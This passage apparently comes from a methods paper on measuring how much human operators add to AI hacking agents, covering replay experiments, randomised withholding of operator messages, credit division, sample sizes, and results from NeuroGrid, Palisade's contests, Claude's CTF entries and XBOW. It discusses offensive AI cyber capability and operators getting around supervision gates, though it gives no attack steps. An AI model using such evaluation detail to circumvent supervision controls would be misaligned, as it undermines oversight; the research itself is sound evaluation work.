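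Restarting the whole task would be a less precise test than replay, which removes the differences that arise before the intervention. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to find out why agents fail, points out that full reruns are costly and can diverge for unrelated reasons.

Agents often recover by themselves, so without the copies that don't receive the operator's message, a researcher would credit the operator with many recoveries she didn't cause. Canale and Soulis selected failed runs whose agent had also failed at least one of two further attempts at the task, and they dropped runs that often succeeded when restarted from an early step. Even so, when they returned to a randomly chosen step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded.

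Canale and Soulis therefore subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the replacement. At the steps the 13 AI models chose, the subtraction lowered their scores by only 2 to 12 points. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, still raised success by 51 points. These results come from AI models correcting small agents in an office simulation, so they don't show how much a human operator adds to a hacking agent. The procedure would work in any test network that researchers can restore.

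Researchers should replay messages that operators sent during a run rather than corrections they suggest afterwards, because a person who can explain a failure in hindsight might have missed it at the time. In the same experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it could read the whole run and knew the run had failed, but by only 31 points on the same runs when it had to decide when to intervene as the run unfolded. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

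Researchers should choose the messages to replay at random from all runs in the directed-agent arm. If they replay only messages from successful runs, they will select too many helpful ones and overestimate how much a typical message adds.

### Where replay can go wrong

Agents behave differently each time, even from identical starting points. Shah notes that models running on a provider's servers can vary even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Researchers should therefore compare two sets of fresh continuations, rather than one set with the original run. They also need enough continuations to account for this variation. Sixty would cost roughly $600 per message at AISI's average of about $10 for a long hacking run, though starting partway through should cost less.

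A snapshot can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots omitted the random-number generator's position. After the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

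The final outcome was the same in all of these cases, and the test followed a fixed script rather than a model's decisions, so it is unclear how much such errors would change a real agent's success rate. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed these errors. To detect them, researchers can run one copy without any change and confirm that it matches the original run for as long as both receive the same actions.

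Replay also requires an environment that researchers can restore to an earlier state. They can restore a simulated company, but not a real one that has reset a password or called the police. Shah excludes tools with real side effects for this reason. Human defenders in a test network also complicate replay because they remember the previous attempt.

Credit is harder to divide when interventions depend on each other. Suppose an operator tells the agent which folder to search and later warns it about a decoy there. The agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither message, 20% with either one alone and 80% with both. Removing either message from the full run lowers the success rate by 60 points, so the two messages appear to add 120 points between them. Adding either message to a run with no help does not change the rate. Together, the messages actually add 60 points, and the Shapley value would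 give 30 to each.

Researchers can find this out by replaying all four combinations. Ten messages would have 1,024 combinations, and 20 continuations of each would require more than 20,000 runs. Shah's method instead estimates the credits from a random sample of orders. A hacking study could also group the messages by stage of the attack.

Even then, removing one message may leave later ones making no sense. The operator warned the agent about the decoy because it had searched the folder she named. If the agent never searches that folder, she would send a different message or none. Letting the agent continue alone avoids this problem, but it measures the value of a message when no further help follows. To measure its value with continued supervision, researchers would need new operators of similar skill to take over the copies, since the original operator already knows what happened.

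### Withholding help at random

When researchers can't restore the environment, they can randomise the help itself.

1. Tell operators before the trial that the software may hold some of their messages.
2. When an operator sends her first substantive message, let the software decide at random whether to deliver it or hold it.
3. Hold it for a fixed time, such as 15 minutes, or for the rest of the run.
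4. Compare all runs with a delivered message with all runs with a held one, whatever the operator does next.
5. Never hold a refusal or a safety stop.

If 60 of 100 runs succeed when the software delivers the operator's message and 45 of 100 succeed when the software holds it back, delivering the message has an estimated effect of 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 29. Every run in the comparison had reached a point where an operator wanted to help, so operators' tendency to step in when the agent is stuck can't bias the result.

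The effect depends on what the operator can do while the message is waiting. If she can send it again, the difference mostly measures how much a delay reduces performance. If the software blocks all her later advice, the difference measures the value of all her help from that point on. Both estimates are useful, but researchers have to state which one they made. The operator may send a second message only because the software held the first, so randomising only the first message keeps the analysis simple.

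Operators who expect half their messages to be held may also adapt by sending them earlier or putting more into each one. Researchers can reduce this by holding one message in five instead of half, although they will need more runs to detect the same effect. The method estimates the average effect of many messages from many operators. Unlike replay, it can't test one particular message, because each message is either delivered or held.

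Software companies already randomise help in a similar way. *Wink* (2026) describes a live test of a system that automatically corrects coding agents when they misbehave. With the system, 5.07% of the agents' tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% in the control group, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. Both differences were statistically significant, but a hacking trial would probably have far too few runs to detect operator effects that small.

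### The case against a single credit figure

When an attack needs both the operator and the agent, even perfect measurements wouldn't reveal a true division of credit. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick tells us nothing about who contributed more.

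Many attacks need both a person and an agent. Suppose neither ever succeeds alone, but together they succeed 80% of the time. The Shapley value gives each of them 40 percentage points of credit, even if the person typed one sentence and the agent ran 5,000 commands, because it assigns equal credit to contributors who add the same amount. An evaluator could instead divide the credit by effort or cost, and no experiment could show that choice to be wrong.

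One split can also describe very different situations.

| Invented pair | Person alone | Agent alone | Together | Shapley credits | Success lost without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40 and 40 | 80 points |
| Their results add up | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40 and 40 | 40 points |
| Either is enough | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40 and 40 | None |

A developer deciding whether to restrict the agent would want to know which pair it was dealing with, because the restriction would stop every attack by the first pair and none by the last. The credits are identical, so they can't be used to distinguish the pairs.

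Lewontin also objects to a common substitute, which divides the variation in results instead of the results themselves. The answer then depends on which operators and agents are in the sample. If every participant uses the same agent, all the differences in results that aren't due to chance will come from the operators, so the agent's share of the variation will be zero even if nobody could have succeeded without it.

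The best argument for reporting a single figure is that readers will otherwise make up their own, probably the agent's share of the actions. The Shapley value at least has explicit assumptions, and it uses what each party achieves alone as well as together. A study can reasonably include it as a summary if it also reports the success rates used to calculate it, since readers can't recover those rates from the credits.

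### What to report instead

A study should report, as its main results, the success rates for the person alone, the agent alone and both together, with their uncertainty. Readers can then see how much the success rate would drop if either party were removed, without treating the two drops as shares of a whole. If a chatbot is the realistic alternative to the agent, the study should also report the success rate for the person with a chatbot.

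An uplift study should report how often the operator's help turned failure into success and how often it did the reverse. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a test of 165 web tasks in which an agent given written guidance solved 20 tasks it had failed without guidance but failed 14 it had solved, a net gain of only six. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, and repeated runs with and without guidance would help to show whether they were. On the 20 tasks solved only with guidance, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, a benefit that the success rate doesn't show.

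For individual attacks, a short description of what the operator and the agent contributed is more useful than a percentage split. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which covers AI-assisted research in information theory, advises against calling a proof simply "human-proved" or "AI-proved", because a mostly AI-generated argument may depend on one crucial human correction. It recommends describing the main components and how AI contributed to them, but acknowledges that this may be impossible after a long collaboration in which contributions have become intertwined. A hacking study could list the interventions it replayed, with the success rate after each one and after the neutral message.

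The description should also cover what people decided before the run began. Saito and colleagues use the term "goal-specification granularity" for how much of the operative decision-making a person fixes when setting up and launching a system. They found that existing technical tools for governing AI neither log nor report it. Researchers running a trial can easily record and report it by publishing the task text, any files given to the agent, and a list of the choices already made in them, such as the target and the method of attack.

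## How many operators, tasks and runs are needed

A study is more likely to detect an effect if the effect is large or the study includes many attempts. The chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is called statistical power. Researchers usually plan for 80% power with a 5% two-sided test, which would wrongly report a difference, in either direction, 5% of the time if none existed.

### Sample sizes for the invented trial

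For two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the standard formula is:

attempts per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in individual results. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

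In the invented trial, novices succeed 70% of the time when directing an agent and 25% with a chatbot. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.2025, or about 16 people per arm. The agent alone succeeds 60% of the time, so the operator adds only 10 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 attempts per arm.

| Comparison | Attempts per arm, novices | Attempts per arm, experts |
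|---|---|---|
| Directed and unaided | 7 | 25 |
| Directed and chat | 16 | 70 |
| Chat and unaided | 97 | 167 |
| Directed and autonomous | 353 | 47 |

Total uplift is therefore far easier to detect than the operator contribution, at least among novices. A trial with 20 novices per arm could show that the agent helps them enormously and still say almost nothing about whether they help the agent. (The formula is unreliable for samples as small as seven, so no one should really run a trial that size.)

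A stricter significance threshold requires more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies in a young field can set bad precedents. At 0.5%, the 353 attempts increase to about 600 and the 16 to 27.

### Adding cheap autonomous runs

The two arms don't have to be the same size, so a study can add autonomous runs to save on directed sessions.

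| Autonomous runs | Directed sessions needed (novices) |
|---|---|
| 353 | 353 |
| 1,000 | 203 |
| 5,000 | 172 |
| Unlimited | 165 |

Increasing the number of agent-only runs from 353 to 1,000 would cost about $6,500 at AISI's average of $10 for a long run. It would save 150 human-directed sessions, or $30,000 if each session costs $200. Adding runs beyond a few thousand gains little, because they can't reduce the chance variation in the directed sessions. The study would still need about 165 directed sessions, however many agent-only runs it included.

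That is a lot for this field. The 16 uplift studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median of 110 participants. Even with unlimited autonomous runs, a study of 110 novices directing an agent would have 80% power to detect only operator contributions of about 12 points or more.

### Why repeated runs do not replace more tasks

The formula treats every attempt as independent, which is wrong when many attempts share a few tasks. Suppose an agent always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four. Its success rate is 60% whether we do ten runs or 10,000. A different ten tasks might have given 40% or 80%, and more runs on the original ten would not reveal this.

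Using the same tasks in both arms reduces the error from the choice of tasks, since a hard task lowers both success rates. But operators may help a lot on some tasks and hinder the agent on others. Suppose the operator contribution averages 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks. With ten tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is 20 ÷ √10, or 6.3 points. Even with unlimited operators and runs, the study would have only about 35% power. Reaching 80% power would take at least 32 tasks.

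Psychologists know this problem from experiments in which people respond to items such as words or pictures. *Power contours* (2019) notes that the number of items limits power even with infinitely many participants. In simulations of one experiment for *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), power stayed below 60% with 20 items and 96 participants but exceeded 80% with 90 items and 45 participants.

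Ignoring the variation between tasks can also produce false findings. Operators who make no difference on average may still happen to help by six points on the ten tasks chosen. With enough attempts at those tasks, the six points will be highly significant in an analysis that ignores this variation. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the false-positive rate of such an analysis can approach 100% as participants are added.

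Researchers who only want to know whether operators help on one particular set of challenges can treat those tasks as fixed and avoid all this. RAND's trial had three attack chains, which is too few to support a statistical claim about attack chains in general.

### A model of operators, tasks and runs

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out a model for experiments that sample both people and the things they respond to. Adapted to a comparison of chat with a directed agent, and to results that are either success or failure, it becomes:

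log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁x + Oᵢ + Oᵢ′x + Tⱼ + Tⱼ′x + Dᵢⱼ

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A 25% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and a 70% chance to 0.85. Working on this scale keeps predicted chances between 0% and 100%.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The average level of success over both arms |
| x | The arm, coded −½ for chat and +½ for directed agent |
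| β₁ | The average effect of directing an agent instead of using a chatbot |
| Oᵢ | How skilled operator i is in general |
| Oᵢ′ | How much more or less than average operator i gains from the agent |
| Tⱼ | How easy task j is in general |
| Tⱼ′ | How much more or less than average the agent helps on task j |
| Dᵢⱼ | How well operator i suits task j, for instance because she knows the software |

The last source of variation is the difference between runs. In the model, each attempt has a chance of success, so attempts with a 70% chance still fail three times in ten on average.

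A study can't always separate these terms. When an operator attempts a task only once, the result mixes her suitability for the task with luck. If she works in only one arm, her general skill also can't be separated from her particular gain from the agent. Autonomous runs have no operator terms, and several runs on each task show how much of the variation in the agent's results comes from luck and how much from task difficulty.

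No simple formula gives the power of this kind of model. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, explain how to estimate it by simulation. Researchers assume a value for the effect and for each source of variation, simulate a data set, and analyse it as they would the real one. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times, and the share of analyses that detect the effect is the estimated power. The result depends heavily on the assumed values, so these should come from a pilot where possible, and researchers should also try pessimistic ones.

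### How many tasks to give each operator

Researchers learn less from two attempts by the same person than from attempts by two people, because a strong operator tends to do well both times. If each operator does m tasks and the correlation between one person's results is ρ, a study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many sessions as it would with a different operator for each session. But each new operator has to be recruited and trained.

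The figures below start from the 165 directed sessions and assume a correlation of 0.1, four hours per session, and two hours to train each operator.

| Tasks per operator | Operators | Sessions | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 165 | 990 |
| 2 | 91 | 182 | 910 |
| 3 | 66 | 198 | 924 |
| 5 | 47 | 235 | 1,034 |

Giving each operator two tasks is the cheapest choice here, by a small margin. The operators should not all get the same two. With a pool of 40 tasks, 91 operators could cover each task four or five times, which would average out much of the variation between tasks without adding sessions.

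### Letting each person work in both conditions

In a within-person design, every participant works in both arms, so differences in general skill cancel out. Comparing chat with no AI takes 194 novices if each works in only one arm (97 per arm), but about 70 if each does one task in both arms and the correlation between a person's two results is 0.3. This design can't be used to measure the operator's contribution, because the autonomous arm has no human participants.

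*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used such a design to study people reproducing the results of scientific papers. Five researchers each attempted ten papers in a random order, five with a coding agent and five without AI. Every paper had at least one attempt of each kind. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long (p = 0.002). This is probably an underestimate, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did.

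The 50 sessions were enough to detect a large effect on time. How far that effect generalises is unclear, because all five participants were authors of the paper with master's degrees in data science. The operators may have added little, since the agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions, but the study didn't test this by running the agent without an operator.

The main danger of a within-person design is carry-over, where experience in one condition changes results in the next. A novice who has watched an agent work may pick up techniques she can use later, even on different tasks. Suppose novices score 70% with the agent in either order, but with the chatbot they score 25% if they use it first and 40% if they use it after the agent. Their average chatbot score over both orders is 32.5%, which reduces the agent's measured lead from 45 points to 37.5.

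Randomising the order of conditions stops ordinary practice from favouring one arm, but it doesn't remove carryover bias. It also lets researchers check for that bias by comparing the arms using only each person's first condition, where nothing has carried over. A break between conditions helps little, because people don't unlearn a technique in a week.

Task length often determines whether operators should alternate between conditions or work in only one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people alternated between conditions on written questions over two months, while 47 others worked in a single condition, typically on one long coding task each. Separate groups are probably better for full attack chains that take a day.

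### Operators who break the rules

Some operators won't follow the supervision level they are assigned. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 operators either to supervise freely or to use gates where they may only answer yes or no, and 20 people in the gate group find a way to give the agent written advice.

| Invented results | Operators | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free supervision | 100 | 75 | 75% |
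| Gates, followed the rule | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Gates, broke the rule | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Gates, everyone | 100 | 66 | 66% |

The effect of assignment, which compares everyone in each arm whatever they did, is a 9-point lead for free supervision. Dropping the 20 rule-breakers would raise the lead to 15 points, but only because it would remove unusually capable people from the other arm while keeping their counterparts in the free-supervision arm.

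To estimate the effect among people who follow the rule, researchers can divide the effect of assignment by the share who did, which gives 9 ÷ 0.8, or about 11 points. Because assignment was random, about 20 people in the free-supervision arm would also have broken the gate rule if they had been assigned to it. If 18 of those 20 succeeded, the other 80 had 57 successes, a rate of 71%, against 60% for the rule-followers at the gates. This estimate assumes that the rule-breakers did as well as they would have under free supervision, so it is off if sneaking advice past the gates slowed them down.

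*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the effect of assignment as the main result and the adjusted figure as a check. That order also suits policy, because some users will get around the gates a developer adds to a product, and the 9-point figure includes such people.

The choice of which participants to count can decide whether a result looks convincing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site laboratory trial, in which 68.8% of all participants assigned to AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance rule, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Only the second result passes the usual 5% threshold, but excluding people by attendance can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

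### Does the effect depend on skill?

A difference in uplift between novices and experts is an interaction, and *Principles and Guidelines* says that detecting one takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect of the same size. The uplift estimate for each group uses only half the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the study needs about 16 times as many people as it would to detect the main effect.

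In RAND's chatbot trial, uplift differed by 13 percentage points between the two skill tiers. If about 30% of people finish the chain, detecting a difference that size would take about 390 people in each of four groups, roughly ten times what RAND had. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells depended on their earlier experience with biology or language models. With 153 participants, this is weak evidence that the effect was the same for everyone.

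Before concluding that AI helps novices but not experts, researchers need to test the difference between the two effects. If they test each skill group separately, only the novices' result could be significant even if the two effects are nearly identical, with one just above the threshold and the other just below.

Researchers can compare the contributions of novice and expert operators without any autonomous runs. Both groups direct the same agent, so its solo success rate cancels when researchers subtract one group's contribution from the other's. In the invented trial, the contributions are 25 and 10 points, and the 15-point gap equals the gap between the 85% and 70% success rates in the directed-agent arm. Detecting it takes about 118 novices and 118 experts.

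### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

Even a sensible sample size calculation can assume completion rates that are far too high, as happened in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of participants to complete the workflow without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that 75 people per arm would give 90% power. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Pilot testing and expert advice had both led them to underestimate the tasks' difficulty. Independent forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

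The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues estimated its power to detect a doubling of the odds of success at about 36%. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 318 people per arm by the standard formula.

Measuring intermediate steps recovers some of the lost information. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although the steps are not independent, since people who fall behind early stay behind. When an agent nearly always succeeds, the time it takes may still vary enough to be worth measuring, as it did for Nadgir and colleagues.

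Autonomous runs can serve as a pilot for the agent, but they can't show how well novices will do unaided or with a chatbot. Measuring that requires a pilot with people, which will probably need to be larger than researchers would like.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power matters less in a descriptive study, whose purpose is to observe how people and AI work together. It suggests that at least 100 people with AI is a reasonable start when successes happen about 1% of the time. At that rate, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no successes, and it takes about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Watching a few operators closely can reveal problems that nobody thought to test, but a small study that finds no successes gives little reassurance that rare ones won't happen.

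### Models that change during the study

A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after the team started designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If such a change affects every arm at the same time, the comparison can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a product that changed during the study. The problem is worse when the change affects one arm more than another.

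Agent updates during a study are especially likely to distort results when operators direct the agent, because researchers can finish the autonomous runs in a day while human sessions take months. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time in January, when the researchers run it alone. An update raises this to 68%, and in March operators directing the agent reach 70%. Operators appear to add 10 points, but they add only 2 to what the updated agent achieves alone. Where the developer can't guarantee a fixed version, researchers should spread the autonomous runs over the whole study, ideally with a few on the same day as each human session.

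Deliberately adding new models during a trial has a similar effect. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, late in the trial. This is realistic, but it means the result can't be attributed to any particular set of models.

### What to fix in advance

Researchers can register a plan publicly before they collect data, which stops them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. For a directed-agent study, the plan should fix:

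1. One main comparison and one main outcome, such as the operator contribution to completed attack chains, with the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. The tasks, or the rule for drawing them from a larger pool.
3. The supervision rules, and what counts as breaking them.
4. The model version, scaffold and budget, and what happens if any of them changes.
5. The number of operators, tasks per operator and autonomous runs, with the assumptions behind them.
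6. The statistical model, including which terms vary between operators and tasks.
7. Any skill groups to compare, and whether the study has enough people to compare them.
8. How to treat people who drop out and runs that the safety monitor stops.

A team needs to set the number of autonomous runs before the study starts, just as it does the number of people. Extra runs are easy to add, so the team could otherwise keep adding them until the difference became significant, which would produce false positives far more than 5% of the time.

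Researchers can change their plan for good reasons if they disclose the changes. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began and a detailed analysis plan later, before they learned which participants were in which group. By then they had replaced their original statistical test with one better suited to very few successes. They had also lowered the threshold for success at one task after finding that the supplies they had given participants made the original target unrealistic.

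They kept a one-sided test throughout, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A study of operators' contribution should use a two-sided test, because operators may well make the agent perform worse.

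## What competitions and bug bounties can show

Public hacking competitions draw far more people than most uplift studies can recruit. NeuroGrid, a competition held in November 2025, had 1,078 active teams. Competition tasks are often new, so neither players nor models can have memorised the answers. Bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities, test hackers on real systems.

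People in competitions and bug bounties decide for themselves whether to use AI. Organisers seldom know how closely anyone supervised an agent, and entrants who fail rarely write about it. More participants would reduce random error but fix none of these problems.

### What happened at NeuroGrid

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, gave AI teams and human-only teams the same 36 challenges over 72 hours. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams registered. The analysis covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. People oversaw the AI teams' agents, which connected to the platform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools.

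Among active teams, 87 AI teams (72.5%, though the company reports 73.3%) and 441 human-only teams (46%) solved at least one challenge. The 95% confidence interval for the 26-point gap is about 18 to 35 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

AI teams had the largest relative lead on medium challenges.

| Difficulty | AI teams' solve rate | Human-only teams' solve rate | Hack The Box's ratio |
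|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 2.40 |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | About 3.4, from the two rates |
| Medium | Not stated | Not stated | 3.89 |
| Hard | Not stated | Not stated | 2.97 |

Among higher-ranked teams, the lead in solve rate shrank and the lead in speed grew.

| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams (for speed, all that solved something) | 3.2 | 1.4 |
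| Top 25% | 2.84 | Not stated |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This comparison favours humans, because there were eight times as many human-only teams and the best of a large group tends to beat the best of a small one. Still, there were three challenges that no AI team solved.

### Why the headline ratios differ

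Hack The Box advertises both that the solve rate with AI was 3.2 times as high as without it and that it was 70% higher. The 70% figure covers only teams that solved at least one challenge. Those teams solved about ten of the 36 challenges (27%) with AI and about six (16%) without it.

Including the active teams that solved nothing widens the gap. If the 27% and 16% are averages over all 36 challenges, the average active AI team solved about 20% of them (0.725 × 27%) and the average active human-only team about 7% (0.46 × 16%). The ratio before rounding is about 2.7.

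The rest of the difference probably arises because Hack The Box calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages the ratios, which gives a challenge that almost nobody solves as much weight as a popular one. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, while 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the average AI team solves only 2.1 times as many challenges as the average human-only team.

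The gap of about 12 percentage points between 20% and 7% is easier to interpret as a measure of uplift than any of these ratios. The ratio can fall while the gain grows. If AI raised ordinary teams from 5% to 15% and top teams from 50% to 85%, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.7 while the gain rose from 10 points to 35. The decline from 3.2 to 1.69 therefore doesn't show that AI helps strong teams less.

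The speed figures also depend on how speed is calculated. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average, while Hack The Box, which compares median times on each challenge, calculates that they were 43% faster. An overall average could favour human-only teams simply because AI teams solved more of the hard challenges, which take longer.

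### Was NeuroGrid a controlled comparison?

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind. The company controlled the challenges and the time limit, but not the makeup of the two groups. Teams chose which event to enter, and the AI event attracted people who could already build or run an agent. Suppose 60% of the AI teams would have solved at least one challenge without AI, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Then 14 points of the 26-point gap would reflect who entered.

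Team size and spending also varied. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes competing alone and finishing in the top four of the human-only event. Partly because of cost, the fifth-placed entrant in the AI event began with a free model and moved to stronger ones later.

That entrant, 0ca (2025), claims in *Neurogrid CTF* to have solved 38 of 45 flags without manual intervention, but also describes restarting agents that had given up and encouraging them to try new approaches. The account lists five solves, out of about 30, under the heading "Human-in-the-Loop". It links to records of most of the runs, so readers can check how much help the agents had. Hack The Box's analysis treats all AI teams as one group, regardless of what their operators did.

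Hack The Box sells training for security staff and testing for AI agents, and its briefing advises companies to invest in both. That commercial interest is no reason to doubt its counts, but the counts alone don't support its advice about careers. The briefing treats lower-ranked teams as early-career staff and medium challenges as mid-career work, although neither a team's rank nor a challenge's difficulty shows what job anyone has.

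Hack The Box drew more cautious conclusions from its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams had a designated agent account, as did 33 of the top 100, which works out to 68% of the top 25 and 21% of the next 75. The company does not claim that agents caused the higher ranks, since the strongest teams may have adopted agents first.

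### Claude's competition entries

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions during 2025, mostly ones designed for humans.

| Competition | Format | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, western qualifier | Defending a network | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF | CTF aimed at high-school students | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 solved |
| AI vs Human | CTF | 30th of 161, with 19 of 20 solved |
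| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, western final | Defending a network | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | Expert CTF | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | Expert CTF | None solved |
| Airbnb's competition | CTF for technology companies | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 solved |

The two zeros make this record more useful than a list of victories, but they date from April 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

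Claude's ranks also depended on what Anthropic's staff did. At picoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window, and much faster when it could use a computer with standard security tools. At AI vs Human, Claude worked alone, but the researcher had started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have finished eight places higher, in 22nd, if it had started on time.

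In the defence competitions, staff improved Claude's tools between the two events and divided its work among specialised roles. Claude also had some advantages over the human teams. The attackers targeted it less aggressively in the qualifier, and in the final it didn't have to defend physical devices such as security cameras.

A rank can also depend on when it is recorded. At Airbnb's competition, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and stood fourth, then solved only two more in two days. CAI, the agent framework from Mayoral-Vilches and his team, finished 20th at AI vs Human, but they report that it was sixth in the first three hours, before they paused it.

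### Palisade's tournaments and the hours behind each agent

Palisade Research, an AI research group, organised AI vs Human with Hack The Box in March 2025. A week later, it held a second AI contest inside the much larger Cyber Apocalypse competition. Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe both events in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They wanted outside teams to compete at getting the most out of AI models, because a single evaluator can easily miss what a model can do.

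AI vs Human used cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine, with the difficulty set so that an older Palisade agent would probably solve about half. This selection suits agents, so the results can't be extended to hacking in general.

CAI's 20th place put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams but only the top 13% of the 158 that solved anything. Cyber Apocalypse was harder and less tailored to agents, and 8,129 human teams registered for it.

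| Agent | Reported development work | AI vs Human (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 solved, 20th | 20 solved, 859th |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Existing product with CTF prompts | 19 solved, 21st | 5 solved, 2,496th |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 solved, 33rd | Did not enter |

The first event could show little benefit from 500 hours of development, because all three agents solved every challenge but one. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's version of Claude Code. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's software couldn't work properly with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. This limitation may therefore matter more than the hours of development.

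Nine start-ups that build offensive AI declined or ignored Palisade's invitation, although another volunteered. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the start-ups had other ways to prove their products. Some might also have expected to do badly. The results can't show how the nine would have done.

### How set-up work can look like autonomy

The person behind Imperturbable repeatedly adjusted its prompts for each type of challenge. The changes discouraged it from guessing flags, made it inspect a task before choosing a strategy, and recommended tools that a model could use easily. If an operator had given the same advice during a run, researchers would have recorded it as human help.

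Seventeen hours of development spread over 20 challenges is 51 minutes of human work per challenge. For CAI, 500 hours comes to 25 hours per challenge. Both agents can still count as autonomous because nobody needs to intervene once they start.

That calculation overstates the human effort if the agent will be reused many times. Spread over 10,000 targets, 500 hours is three minutes each. Entrants should therefore report their total set-up time and how much of it they spent on that contest. An attacker could reuse a general tool with little extra effort, but would have to repeat any work tailored to one set of challenges.

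### XBOW's rise on HackerOne

Bug bounties give agents targets that nobody designed for a test. In 2025, an AI system from the security company XBOW reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform that runs many bug bounties. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, reports that the system then ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, and that the company stopped trying to rank highly after that.

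XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the system as needing no human input, but people helped turn programme rules into lists of permitted targets, and XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. Engineers had also built automatic checks to confirm the findings. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work at XBOW, credits its success to checks that don't rely on a language model.

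XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and gives the status of 1,044.

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged, meaning that the programme accepted the report for action | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative, with no action needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

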